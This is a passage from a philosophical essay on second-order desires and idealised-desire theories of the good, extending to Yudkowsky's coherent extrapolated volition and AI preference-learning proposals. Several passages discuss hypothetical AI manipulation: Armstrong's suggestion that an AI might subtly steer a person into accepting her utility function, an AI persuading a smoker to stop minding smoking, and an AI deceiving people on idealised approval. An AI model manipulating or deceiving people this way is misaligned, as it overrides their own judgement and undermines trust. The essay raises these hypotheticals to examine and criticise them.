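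Railton's definition also combines two questions, whether a thing is good for someone and whether it would be good for them to want it. Suppose a woman can't sleep because she is desperate to sleep. Her informed self would want her to stop wanting sleep and stop pursuing it, since trying to fall asleep keeps her awake. But sleep would still be good for her. Railton could instead define her good as whatever her informed self would want to happen to her. That definition correctly counts sleep as good for her, but it no longer requires her informed self to want anything about her desires.

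Smith's definition in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about actions. For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires more coherent. She may acquire a general desire that supports several particular ones, or lose a desire that fits badly with the rest.

This lets Smith's theory remove Martin's jealousy in a way that Brandt's cannot. Martin wants to trust Elena, wants her to be free to choose her friends and wants not to be jealous. These desires support one another, and his jealousy conflicts with all three. A fully rational Martin would probably lose it, even if no fact would make it fade. His second-order desire contributes to this result only as one desire among several. In a man who cared mostly about honour and possession, the same demand for coherence might remove the wish not to be jealous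 instead.

The fully rational self also takes the actual person's faults into account. In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Smith uses Watson's example of the squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But he would want the actual player to leave the court instead, because the actual player might well hit the opponent if he got close. Similarly, a rational Martin might have no trouble watching Elena dance with a friend, but want the actual Martin to stay at home.

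Smith did not think second-order desires could justify what a person cares about. According to Sobel, he argued in *The Moral Problem* that theorists who follow Hume have no good reason to appeal to these desires instead of the strongest desire. His contribution to Smith, Lewis and Johnston's 1989 symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, helps to explain why. He dislikes it when people constantly grin, but does not care much whether he keeps disliking it. If someone gave him a method and a motive for losing this distaste, he would readily consider it, but he would not consider losing his concern for justice so lightly.

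One explanation might be that he would dislike himself if he stopped caring about justice. Smith replies that this leaves the concern just as arbitrary, because a version of him who cared only for himself might equally dislike the man he is now. Someone from Leningrad can explain her love of the city by saying she grew up there, but she has no grounds for disapproving of a Berliner who loves Berlin. Smith thinks people want more than this for justice, namely reasons that would convince any rational creature.

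By this standard, Martin cannot condemn his jealousy just by pointing out that he dislikes it. He would do better to argue that it is unfair to restrict Elena's friendships because of a suspicion he knows to be false. Smith hoped that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, so that such an argument could in principle reach everyone, but nobody has shown that they would. In 2024, Smith wrote that his views had changed since the book, perhaps most of all about the metaphysical ambitions of metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), but he still favoured a similar dispositional theory of value.

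### Wanting to want as the test

Lewis gave second-order desire the central place that Smith denied it. His contribution to the symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (reprinted in 1999), starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. More exactly, something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He must then explain what valuing is, what kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are and whether the definition holds necessarily.

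Lewis argued that to value something is to want to want it. He distinguished this from simply wanting it because an addict like Frankfurt's unwilling one wants a high that he does not value. The addict values an ordinary, sober state of mind, which he wants to want but does not want. The things a person can value include ways the world might be and ways she herself might be.

For Lewis, the ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing desired. Someone who has little idea what it would be like to live without law, loyalty or love may long for such a life, but Lewis thinks this longing shows little about whether that life is a value. Learning more facts about it might not help if he still could not imagine it. As Sobel notes, Lewis requires an accurate imagination rather than knowledge of every truth.

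By "we", Lewis meant roughly the speaker and people with similar dispositions, not necessarily everyone. Applying the definition to Martin alone means asking what he would be disposed to value. Suppose he imagines very fully what it would be like if Elena had no male friends, picturing his own relief, her loneliness and the evenings they would spend at home. He still wants it and still wishes he didn't, so on Lewis's definition it is not a value for him.

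His jealousy can therefore pass Brandt's test of whether a desire would persist and fail Lewis's test of whether the person would want to have it. Selection may have made some drives very persistent, but a drive's persistence doesn't show that the person would want to have it. It might even make him want to lose the drive more, as it did for Sophocles.

The reverse can also happen. A man may have a weak desire to read poetry that disappears as soon as he thinks vividly about how long it takes, but still want to want to read it. His desire to read poetry fails Brandt's test, but reading poetry may still be a value for him by Lewis's test.

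Lewis's test doesn't necessarily support Martin's present wish, either. If Martin vividly imagined a marriage without jealousy, he might find it cold and want to keep the jealousy. Under the test, what he would want to want if he were fully acquainted with both lives matters more than what he wants to want today.

Lewis's definition also complicates the question of whether freedom from jealousy is itself a value. Wanting to be free of jealousy is already a second-order desire, so wanting to want that freedom is a third-order desire. By the definition, freedom from jealousy is a value for Martin only if he would be disposed to have this third-order desire. He probably meets this condition, since he does not regret wishing he were less jealous. But a man who wished he could stop worrying about his jealousy and enjoy being possessive would not meet it. Neither what he wants out of jealousy nor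 freedom from it would be a value for him.

Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. He holds that we can still be wrong about value, since we can be wrong about how we would respond after imagining something fully. He also denies that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admits that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying this. If everyone's second-order desires had favoured jealousy, people would have applied the word "value" to the things they desired out of jealousy.

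He also says that the theory connects value and motivation conceptually. The connection is not tight, because Martin can want to want Elena to have male friends and still not want her to have them. In a footnote, Smith has reservations about the kind of connection Lewis's theory secures. Martin's behaviour may also be rational in another sense. Daniel Nolan's *What Would Lewis Do?* explains that in Lewis's theory of decision, a rational agent maximises expected value given her beliefs. If "value" there measures how much the agent wants each outcome, it may be rational for Martin to check the phone tonight, even though doing so promotes nothing he values.

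Gilbert Harman's *Desired Desires* (1993) criticises Lewis's account of valuing. One difficulty is that a second-order desire can be purely instrumental. The sleepy person's wish to like Mountain Dew, for example, doesn't show that she values the drink.

A defender of Lewis can answer that valuing requires wanting the desire for its own sake. But suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, to be a person with great passions, and so wants to love opera. Loving opera would be an instance of having a great passion and not just a means to it, yet she may see nothing good in opera itself. To deny that she values opera, the defender would have to add that she must want the desire because of what is good about opera. Lewis could not add this without explaining "good", which is close to what he set out to define.

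Harman also questioned whether second-order attitudes are as special as Frankfurt supposed. On Harman's view, to intend to take a walk is to intend that this very intention lead you to walk. Anyone who forms intentions, perhaps including some animals, therefore has an attitude about what moves her. If this is right, having such an attitude can't be enough to make someone a person or to show what she values. But Martin can intend to check Elena's phone, and intend that this intention lead him to do it, while wishing he had no urge to. Lewis's theory concerns that kind of wish, and Harman's point about intentions doesn't bear on how common such wishes are.

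### One judge for every life

Railton's and Lewis's theories both require someone who understands what it is like to live in very different ways. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that one person could understand all the lives open to her.

In Sobel's example, someone who tried to compare all her possible first kisses by experiencing each would fail, because after the first she could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never been kissed. A similar problem arises for whole lives. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community may be not knowing about the alternatives, and an adviser who knows every alternative cannot experience that.

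Perhaps she could live each life without remembering the others, and get all the memories back at the end. But she might then remember being content in the closed community in one life and finding such places suffocating in another. She would have some temperament when she compared the two memories, and her verdict could depend on what it was.

Rosati emphasised that what a person can appreciate depends on her character as well as her information. A suspicious man and a trusting man could know the same facts about a marriage and respond to them differently. If Martin-Plus has only one of these temperaments, he may fail to appreciate what a man with the other finds in the marriage. If he changes enough to appreciate both, Martin can reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so unlike him should determine what is good for him.

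An adviser who had known much better lives might also give poor advice about an ordinary one. Sobel suggested in 1994 that the adviser might see her actual self's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and want it to end. If so, her advice would reflect her disappointment more than what was good for her actual self.

These objections are strongest against a theory meant to rank every possible life. Martin needs to compare only two versions of one marriage, and he may remember weeks when he was not jealous. Some theories also require less than full information. Bernard Williams, for example, required only that a person have no false beliefs. Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being, although he does not claim to have answered every criticism, including his own.

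### Why actual desires are not enough

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why the theories above, which hold that desires make things good, should correct people's desires before consulting them. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to keep her watch charged because there is a correct time that it may fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and she would not have that reason. Similarly, if informed desires are better at detecting what is good, then things must already be good independently of those desires, which contradicts the theories.

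One reason given for idealising desires is that it makes the theory agree with our judgements about particular cases. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart would not benefit from marrying him if they were incompatible. Enoch replies that this looks like adjusting the theory to get answers we believe for other reasons. Lewis pointed out that people try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure of its value. Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover.

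However, Enoch admits that his argument causes no trouble for philosophers who say that our ordinary idea of value is confused and offer idealised desires as a replacement that keeps the best of it. Sobel observes that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all presented their theories in roughly this spirit.

Sobel also answers Enoch's question directly. He agrees that the point of idealising is to reveal some existing facts, but says these are facts about what an option would be like, not about whether it is good. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart has a false picture of the marriage, so in a sense she wants the marriage she imagines and not the one she would get. If desires make things good for people, it makes sense to count the ones that respond to what their objects are really like.

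He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her rinse her mouth between flavours and change the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. This helps her find out what each flavour tastes like. The testers can choose these precautions without knowing her favourite or assuming that any flavour is best independently of her liking it.

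Enoch also argued that a theory has to rely on actual desires if it is to connect a person with her good. Railton wanted to avoid defining someone's good in a way that left him intolerably alienated from it. But according to Sobel, someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream need not feel alienated by being told that she would love it. Her own tastes connect her to this good, even if she has no desire for butter pecan yet.

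Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and others have proposed different answers. *Normative Reasons*, a later essay, compares reasons with colours. Even if being red consists in looking red to people, we can specify that they must be looking in good light. The essay also argues that our talk about reasons presupposes only that we can be wrong about them, not that they exist independently of us. Dale Dorsey argues that the central idea of subjectivism, the view that a person's attitudes determine her good, itself calls for idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

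Sobel's answer works well for Fred's diamond and the high-school sweetheart, but it helps much less with Martin. Martin knows what it would be like if Elena had no male friends, and he still wants that. His jealousy is a desire for its object as it really is, so Sobel's reason for idealising does not count against the desire. Anyone who discounts the desire because Martin doesn't want to have it needs some other reason for doing so.

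Enoch noticed that the problem extends beyond information. Robert Noggle gives special weight to the desires a person most strongly identifies with, and Donald Hubin gives it to her actual desires for things as ends. Neither view relies on hypothetical desires, but Enoch still asks why only some desires should count. The same question applies to wanting to want in Lewis's definition. It is less pressing for theories based on actual desires, such as the one Chris Heathwood defends.

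### Choosing whom to trust

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not want it. Defenders of idealisation usually imagine an ideal Harriet who has lost the sadistic desire. Carlsmith points out that the wish and the sadism are both desires, and asks why the wish should take priority.

He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a special place in its design. One could make Clippy more knowledgeable and check that it still has the same goal, but idealising it would add little because one could read the goal directly. People have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, with no special place where their goals are written. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into a consistent set of values, but there is nothing to check the result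 against.

This makes it hard to tell which procedures improve someone's values and which merely change them. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists, people who care only for themselves. An altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. She now thinks the novel would corrupt her, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. Martin could be in the same position with a book that persuaded men to be proud of their jealousy.

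Carlsmith considers letting a person's own attitudes decide which idealisation procedure to use. These could be her actual attitudes, including her wishes about what kind of person to be, but those wishes may conflict, and she may be mistaken about which procedure to trust. Using the attitudes she would have after idealisation is circular, because one must already have chosen a procedure to find out what they are. It isn't enough that the resulting person approves of the procedure either, because a brainwashed person could approve of the brainwashing.

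More information does not solve the problem, and can make it worse. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. This self says the patterns are a bit like happiness but cannot make the actual Carlsmith, who would prefer a world of happy puppies, see their appeal. The larger self may understand something important, or he may have become an alien, and Carlsmith doubts that there has to be a fact about which.

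Different procedures might give many of the same results. Carlsmith doesn't expect many of his possible ideal selves to want to eat bricks, and he thinks their agreement can be a good reason to listen to them. Where they disagree, he treats them as advisers and thinks the actual person has to choose which to trust. A friend worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self.

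On this view, Martin can consult a version of himself who kept the jealousy and one who lost it, then decide which to become. But he may decide differently on a calm morning than at midnight, when Elena isn't home or answering her phone. If his choice creates the standard, the midnight decision is a mistake only if it defeats something else he wants. To say that he should trust the morning decision more, he would have to appeal to how he wants to make such choices, which is another desire about himself.

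## Coherent extrapolated volition and the wish to be a better person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed that what a superintelligent AI does should depend partly on people's desires about themselves. He had in mind an AI so capable that its goals would largely determine the future. Its makers could give it some good principles, but he thought they would leave out most of what people care about. An AI that followed ten principles perfectly might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty, if liberty was not among the ten. The makers might also choose the wrong principles. If Americans had built such an AI in 1800, most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have banned it permanently.

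Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out the extrapolated volition of humankind as a whole, which is what we would want if we had more knowledge and quicker minds, if we "were more the people we wished we were", and if we had spent longer growing up together. He included the last condition because people form their values in the company of others, so the AI should not predict what each of us would become in isolation.

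"Coherent" refers to agreement between people. The AI would act where their extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough, taking into account how strong and clear the wishes were as well as how many people held them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. If people's wishes did not agree on anything, the AI should shut down safely. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point, and its first result might be a different procedure that people would prefer. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article for the explanatory website Arbital, he considers the goal far too complicated for anyone's first attempt at a very capable AI, which should be given a limited task instead.

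### Fred and Steve

To explain the clause about the people we wished we were, Yudkowsky returns to Fred, who chose the wrong box. Fred has now decided to murder Steve, because, he says, Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky would not help with a murder in any case, but he asks whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred. He supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind and predict how it will develop, and that we find four things:

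1. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
2. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. He will eventually realise that there are no such beings, but his wish to be free of hatred will keep growing stronger.
3. He wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and his concern for Steve's victims is a rationalisation.
4. If he hated less, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it.

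Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He suspects that if people could routinely change their own minds, they would see Fred's regret about Steve much as they see his regret about box A.

Learning his real motive might be enough to stop Fred, since he thinks hatred is a bad reason to kill. If he still wanted to go ahead, the case against the murder would depend on the fourth finding, which is about a Fred with different feelings as well as better information. But we could equally imagine a Fred with more hatred, who would look back on sparing Steve with contempt. We can't use predicted regret to decide which of these two men to consult. Yudkowsky weakens the hatred because Fred wishes to hate no one, so the second-order desire determines which way Fred's feelings are changed.

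The second finding is about whether that wish depends on the myth Fred acquired with it. If the wish would disappear when he stopped believing the myth, it would be no better than his guess about the diamond. It survives, so it passes a test much like Brandt's. Lewis used wanting to want to define what a person values, and Railton asked a better-informed self for advice. Yudkowsky first changes Fred in the direction Fred himself favours, then asks the changed Fred what he wants.

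Yudkowsky uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what we, being human, wish we were. Fred's hatred is human, and his wish to hate no one is humane. Kindness is not part of this definition, so if a man wished he were more ruthless, that ruthlessness would be humane. Yudkowsky clearly expects, though, that most people wish they were kinder.

He adds that the AI should consider only those desires and parts of Fred's personality that Fred would want it to consider, and should settle which these are before working out what Fred's volition favours. Wanting a desire counted is not quite the same as wanting to have it. A man who is terrified of flying may wish he weren't, but want the AI to consider his fear when planning his holidays for as long as he has it. A mother may be glad that she loves her own children more than other people's, but not want the AI to count that preference when it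 decides who gets a scarce vaccine.

The later account on Arbital describes this part of the proposal differently, listing three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more "reflectivity", meaning self-knowledge and some self-control. Yudkowsky notes there that self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others. If Fred's hatred were in charge, better self-control would help him suppress his pity. The 2004 wording at least specifies that Fred's wishes about himself are in charge.

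### Distance, muddle and spread

The more the AI changes Fred in its predictions, the less certain it is that the result still represents him. Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, but expected to replace them once he had worked out more of the theory.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, as with sparing Steve, he would need a long education and much argument before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

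Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's volition, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Spread is how unpredictable her volition is. If there is a 30% chance that she will want a banana tomorrow, and the AI can't find out more, it should take both possibilities into account.

A person's wish to be better can increase spread if she hasn't decided what "better" means for her. For example, a young doctor may be unable to decide whether to become gentler or tougher. She might work in a hospice if she became gentler or in a war zone if she became tougher, and her friends, home and opinions would differ too, so this one undecided question makes many other predictions uncertain. The wish can also reduce spread, when several possible futures lead to the same improved person. In Yudkowsky's example, someone can't choose between living in Detroit and Salt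 Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

The same wish can put a lot of distance between us and our future selves. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves have an 80% chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it might justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He would therefore make it much easier for distant selves to veto an action than to demand one.

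He sets a stricter limit for people who want to help their friends. They should do only what the friend would readily agree to, because humans are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering with others "for their own good". If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. The AI he proposes could go further than Fred's friends and act on a medium-distance volition that Fred would reject today. This is defensible only if the AI predicts people much better than they predict each other.

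### What a wiser person would mean by "wiser"

One early reader suggested that a few wise people might have a better volition than everyone else, which the others would come to share as they grew wiser. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would first need a definition of "wiser". It cannot get one by working out what a wiser Fred would mean by the word, because it needs the definition to work out what a wiser Fred is like. He compares this to trying to discover which definition of the invented word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier.

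More knowledge and faster thinking seem to avoid this problem, because one can give Fred facts and time without deciding what wisdom is. Yudkowsky therefore starts with them:

1. Predict a Fred who knows more and has thought for longer, and find out what he means by wisdom.
2. Change him in that direction, and find out what this wiser Fred means by wisdom.
3. Repeat the second step, keeping track of the growing distance, until the answer stops changing.

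On his account, the extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self", without help from the person you would become.

Suppose that in Fred's idea of wisdom, kindness has a weight of 0.4 when it conflicts with honesty, and that each successive Fred would choose a weight halfway between his own and 0.8. The weights would be 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on, approaching 0.8. Real people might not settle like this. A timid woman may wish to be bold, then prefer caution once she is bold. Others might settle at different points depending on where they began. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several stable endpoints, each best by its own standard, and did not mind which one people reached as long as it was a good place to live.

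Starting with knowledge is also not entirely neutral because, as Velleman argued against Brandt, the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how he pictures them. It also matters whether Fred learns the facts before or after he decides which of his desires should count.

### How the order can change the result

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows why. Fred has inherited enough money to do one of three things, and a different desire favours each.

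| Desire | What he would do with the money | Strength now | Wants it counted now | Strength when informed | Wants it counted when informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred of Steve | Drive Steve out of business | 9 | No | 9 | No |
| Wish to help orphans | Give to an orphanage | 6 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Love of solitude | Buy a fishing boat | 5 | No | 5 | Yes |

Two facts explain the changes. The director of the orphanage pockets most of what people give, so Fred would be less keen on giving if he knew. Fred is also much kinder after a day's fishing, though he believes that time alone makes him cold.

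Suppose that Fred acts on his strongest remaining desire. If the AI goes by strength alone, that desire is his hatred, at 9, and he ruins Steve. If endorsement comes first, Fred strikes out his hatred and his love of solitude. He then learns the facts, and his wish to give to the orphanage falls to 3, but it is the only desire left, so the director gets the money. If information comes first, his hatred is at 9, his wish to give at 3 and his love of solitude at 5. The informed Fred strikes out only the hatred, so he buys the boat.

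Putting information first seems better in this case, because Fred struck out his love of solitude by mistake. The AI could get the same result by letting him restore desires he had struck out. But suppose one of the facts is that Steve has been mocking Fred for years. If Fred still hated Steve when he learned this, he might decide that his hatred is justified and want it counted after all, and then it would win with 9. If he had already lost the hatred, the same fact might only have made him sad.

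Yudkowsky does not commit himself to one order. He would accept an AI that tried one and, if people's wishes failed to cohere, tried a second before giving up. He wants to keep such a search small so that it does not force agreement where there is none. But two orders might each produce agreement on different things, and the AI would then act on the result of whichever order its programmers had told it to try first.

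### Armstrong's synthesis and its critics

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2019 to do without most of this extrapolation. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces his research agenda, in which an AI would infer one person's preferences and combine them into a utility function. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

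Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect in the person's own mental picture, such as being rich rather than poor, or taking the main road rather than an alley where she might meet a mugger. The AI would also include preferences she would form if someone asked her a simple question. The question must stay close to her ordinary life, since people can talk one another into almost anything. The AI would then weight each preference by its intensity, extend it to unfamiliar situations and add up the results.

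Preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Yudkowsky's rule excludes Fred's hatred entirely if he wants it excluded, whereas Armstrong's approach lowers its weight according to how strongly Fred wants to be rid of it. If the strengths in the table are used as weights, a vague wish to be rid of the hatred might reduce its weight from 9 to 7.2, which is still more than the orphanage's 6. A firmer wish might halve it to 4.5, and the orphanage would then have the greater weight. Armstrong explicitly allows a strong desire, such as a deep love for a particular person, to outweigh a weak meta-preference.

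Some meta-preferences could also strengthen themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so if it raised the weight of simple preferences, it would raise its own weight. Armstrong prevents this by arranging preferences in levels and letting each preference adjust only those on lower levels, though he admits that some self-referring preferences remain a problem.

His earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, records a person's endorsement of a value separately from the value itself. This distinguishes the unwilling addict, who has a strong desire with a negative endorsement, from a man who has never wanted the drug and so has no desire to endorse or disown. A commenter on the post found the separation confusing and had expected a value that someone judges to be bad to get a negative score, but a single negative number for the addict would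 not show that he craves the drug.

The procedure corrects errors of fact, but it does not make anyone better than she wants to be. Armstrong says that a bigoted or selfish person will get a bigoted or selfish utility function. He also predicts that when a machine tells someone "this is what you really prefer", she will almost inevitably say no. He suggests involving her in constructing the function, but also says the AI might subtly manipulate her into accepting the result. A commenter replied that if people found out, they would trust the AI less and rebel more. People would also have a reason to object in advance, since few people want a machine to secretly change their desires.

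In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner likes the outline better than most proposals but thinks it has too many parts designed by hand. He compares it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features for computers to look for before larger models with more computing power and far fewer designed parts did better. He is also wary of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI put them into practice. Each extra step of this kind makes him trust the AI less.

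This criticism also applies to Yudkowsky's proposal. A man may announce that he wants all his desires to follow from one simple principle. He would probably abandon the principle as soon as it required him to neglect his daughter, but an AI that gave his announcement great weight might reshape his other desires to fit it. Armstrong's proposal offers some protection, because a strong love for his daughter can counterbalance the principle. A rule that uses the man's endorsements to decide which desires count offers less, unless he thinks about his daughter before deciding what to endorse.

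Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy, feared that the synthesis would make people's unexamined meta-preferences permanent. He would worry less if it started from someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, but he thought many people had terrible meta-preferences. Even then, the AI would have to learn how MacAskill does philosophy, since he wants to work out his values that way, and nobody knows how to teach this to a machine. Wei Dai preferred to wait until people understood philosophical reasoning better, and if necessary to coordinate internationally so that competition did not force anyone to settle their values too early.

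Armstrong answered that where someone has bad meta-preferences, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That would protect the man's daughter, but in practice the designers would have to decide which meta-preferences are bad. Armstrong was fairly comfortable with this. He did not think there was a single correct set of values to find, so he aimed for an adequate result and accepted that some choices along the way would be arbitrary.

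### Recent proposals

Since then, some researchers have questioned the aim itself. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences represent human values adequately in the first place. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep preferences but point out that AI systems change them. Recommendations on YouTube can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat a person's preferences as something that develops partly under the AI's influence, and they place five limits on that influence, which they call meta-preferences:

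1. Inner coherence: the AI must not cause too much conflict among her urges, goals, commitments and values.
2. Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. Bounded influence: the AI must not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
4. Epistemic integrity: it must not add to the factual errors behind her preferences.
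5. Empowerment under uncertainty: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Despite the name, designers impose these limits, and a given person might not want all of them. The second has a simple form:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is her preferences at the final time T, D is how dissatisfied she is with τ, judged by those preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers allow. Because D depends on her final preferences, an AI could meet this limit by persuading a smoker to stop minding that she smokes. The first limit would not prevent this, since the persuasion would also end her inner conflict. The third limit would restrict such persuasion, but it would equally restrict an AI that helped her to quit.

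The smoker's original wish to lose her craving distinguishes the two AIs, but the formula for coherence gives that wish no special standing. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a comparison with no intervention is useful for limiting manipulation but is not enough in cases such as addiction. They leave open which changes should count as improvements.

Another approach is to have people reflect for themselves. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes using a language model to guide users through a dialogue about their values, until they can state preferences they had not put into words before. The AI can then talk to the actual Fred instead of predicting a distant one. But its questions may shape his answers. Kanwal and Tran cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how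 many die, although the odds are the same.

Others object to the idea that there is one answer to find. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises the assumption that something "true and deep" can be discovered beneath people's disagreements. The criticism still applies if coherent extrapolated volition is treated as an ideal that nobody can reach, because the ideal still takes precedence over what people actually want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and aims to support many people and organisations with different goals. Yudkowsky allowed that humankind might want nothing coherent, in which case his AI would do nothing and people would still need another way to live with their differences.

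*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's theory is "volitional all the way down", meaning that the only test of a right answer is what people would want. It proposes instead a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which an AI must respect regardless of what anyone would want on reflection. Yudkowsky's AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised people would approve of the deception as a kindness, whereas an AI with this floor would not. The paper defends the floor by arguing that almost any set of goals requires these things to succeed.

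Yudkowsky considered a similar idea in 2004, when a reader wanted the AI to protect certain rights regardless of what the majority's volition favoured. He guessed that people would eventually choose a bill of rights, but refused to write one himself because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. The floor is shorter than a bill of rights and easier to check, so it may contain fewer mistakes. But if almost every goal requires honesty, most extrapolated people would want honesty anyway, and the floor matters only when they would not. In those cases, honesty's usefulness for most goals is a weak reason to overrule them.

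### People who do not wish to be kinder

Fred will become kinder by becoming more like the person he wishes he were only if he wishes to be kinder. Some people may not have that wish, and Yudkowsky considers the objection that most of humanity are "rotten bastards" whose extrapolated wishes would be no better than their present ones.

Yudkowsky's first reply is that anyone who says this is comparing people with something nicer, and a human mind produced the comparison. When we imagine a cruel future and think "Yuck", the reaction is ours, and the AI would take it into account. He also argues against having the programmers extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred, because the judgement that compassion is better is itself a human one. He thinks it should enter the procedure through people's own wishes to be better, so that the programmers don't have to guess.

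This works for anyone who recoils at cruelty, including a cruel man who is ashamed of himself, but not for a cruel man who has no such reaction. Yudkowsky thinks the wish to be better exists in every culture, but he calls his evidence for this worthless, and he takes seriously the possibility that only 20% of people care about being nice. The other 80% might then agree to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm the 80%.

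He nevertheless refused to let the programmers adjust the result, because he thought that would be a way of taking over the world. They could only decline to run it. One possibility was a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. If the judge said no, the programmers might try again with a different starting point, such as an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. They would have about three attempts, so that they could not keep trying until they got an outcome they liked.

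The later account adds a check with several stages. According to Arbital, the AI would first extrapolate everyone, then ask only whether the extrapolated volitions of those who contributed to the project would accept the result. If not, it would extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person that would act without concern for others given unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated volitions rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. Yudkowsky sees a certain justice in the exclusion, since people who think it is fine to act unilaterally cannot complain when others unilaterally exclude that part of them.

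The second attempt departs from his original rule by discounting a desire because of its effect on other people rather than its owner's attitude to it. Fred's hatred dropped out because Fred wanted it to, but this filter would remove a ruthless man's ruthlessness even if he had thought about it carefully and was proud of it.

A small number of cruel people could also cause trouble. Nick Bostrom had proposed settling disagreements between moral theories through an imaginary parliament whose members bargain with one another, and Yudkowsky suggested using something similar for people's volitions. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, he accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's version, if the members fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell, and that this would be 100 times as bad for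 the others as a heaven would be good. For the other 99%, the expected value of failing to agree is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future in exchange for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator.

He also argued, more hopefully, that hatreds tend to cancel out because they have different targets. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Protestants and Catholics in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. If many people wish to be kinder, even moderately, that could have a large effect on what humankind coherently wants.

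However, kind people can want very different things. In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Both may give to the same charities today, but with unlimited power the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith calls the idea that most humans would converge on reflection a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also points out that many people care mainly about themselves, their families and their communities, and that reflection may not make them more impartial. A father who puts his own children first might still want to be that kind of father after years of reflection.

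## Whether a second-order desire speaks for the person

Lewis and Yudkowsky both give a person's wishes about her own desires a say that her other desires lack. A defender can answer Carlsmith's question about why Harriet's wish should take priority over her sadism with an argument that draws on Frankfurt:

1. When a person's desires conflict, she can side with one of them.
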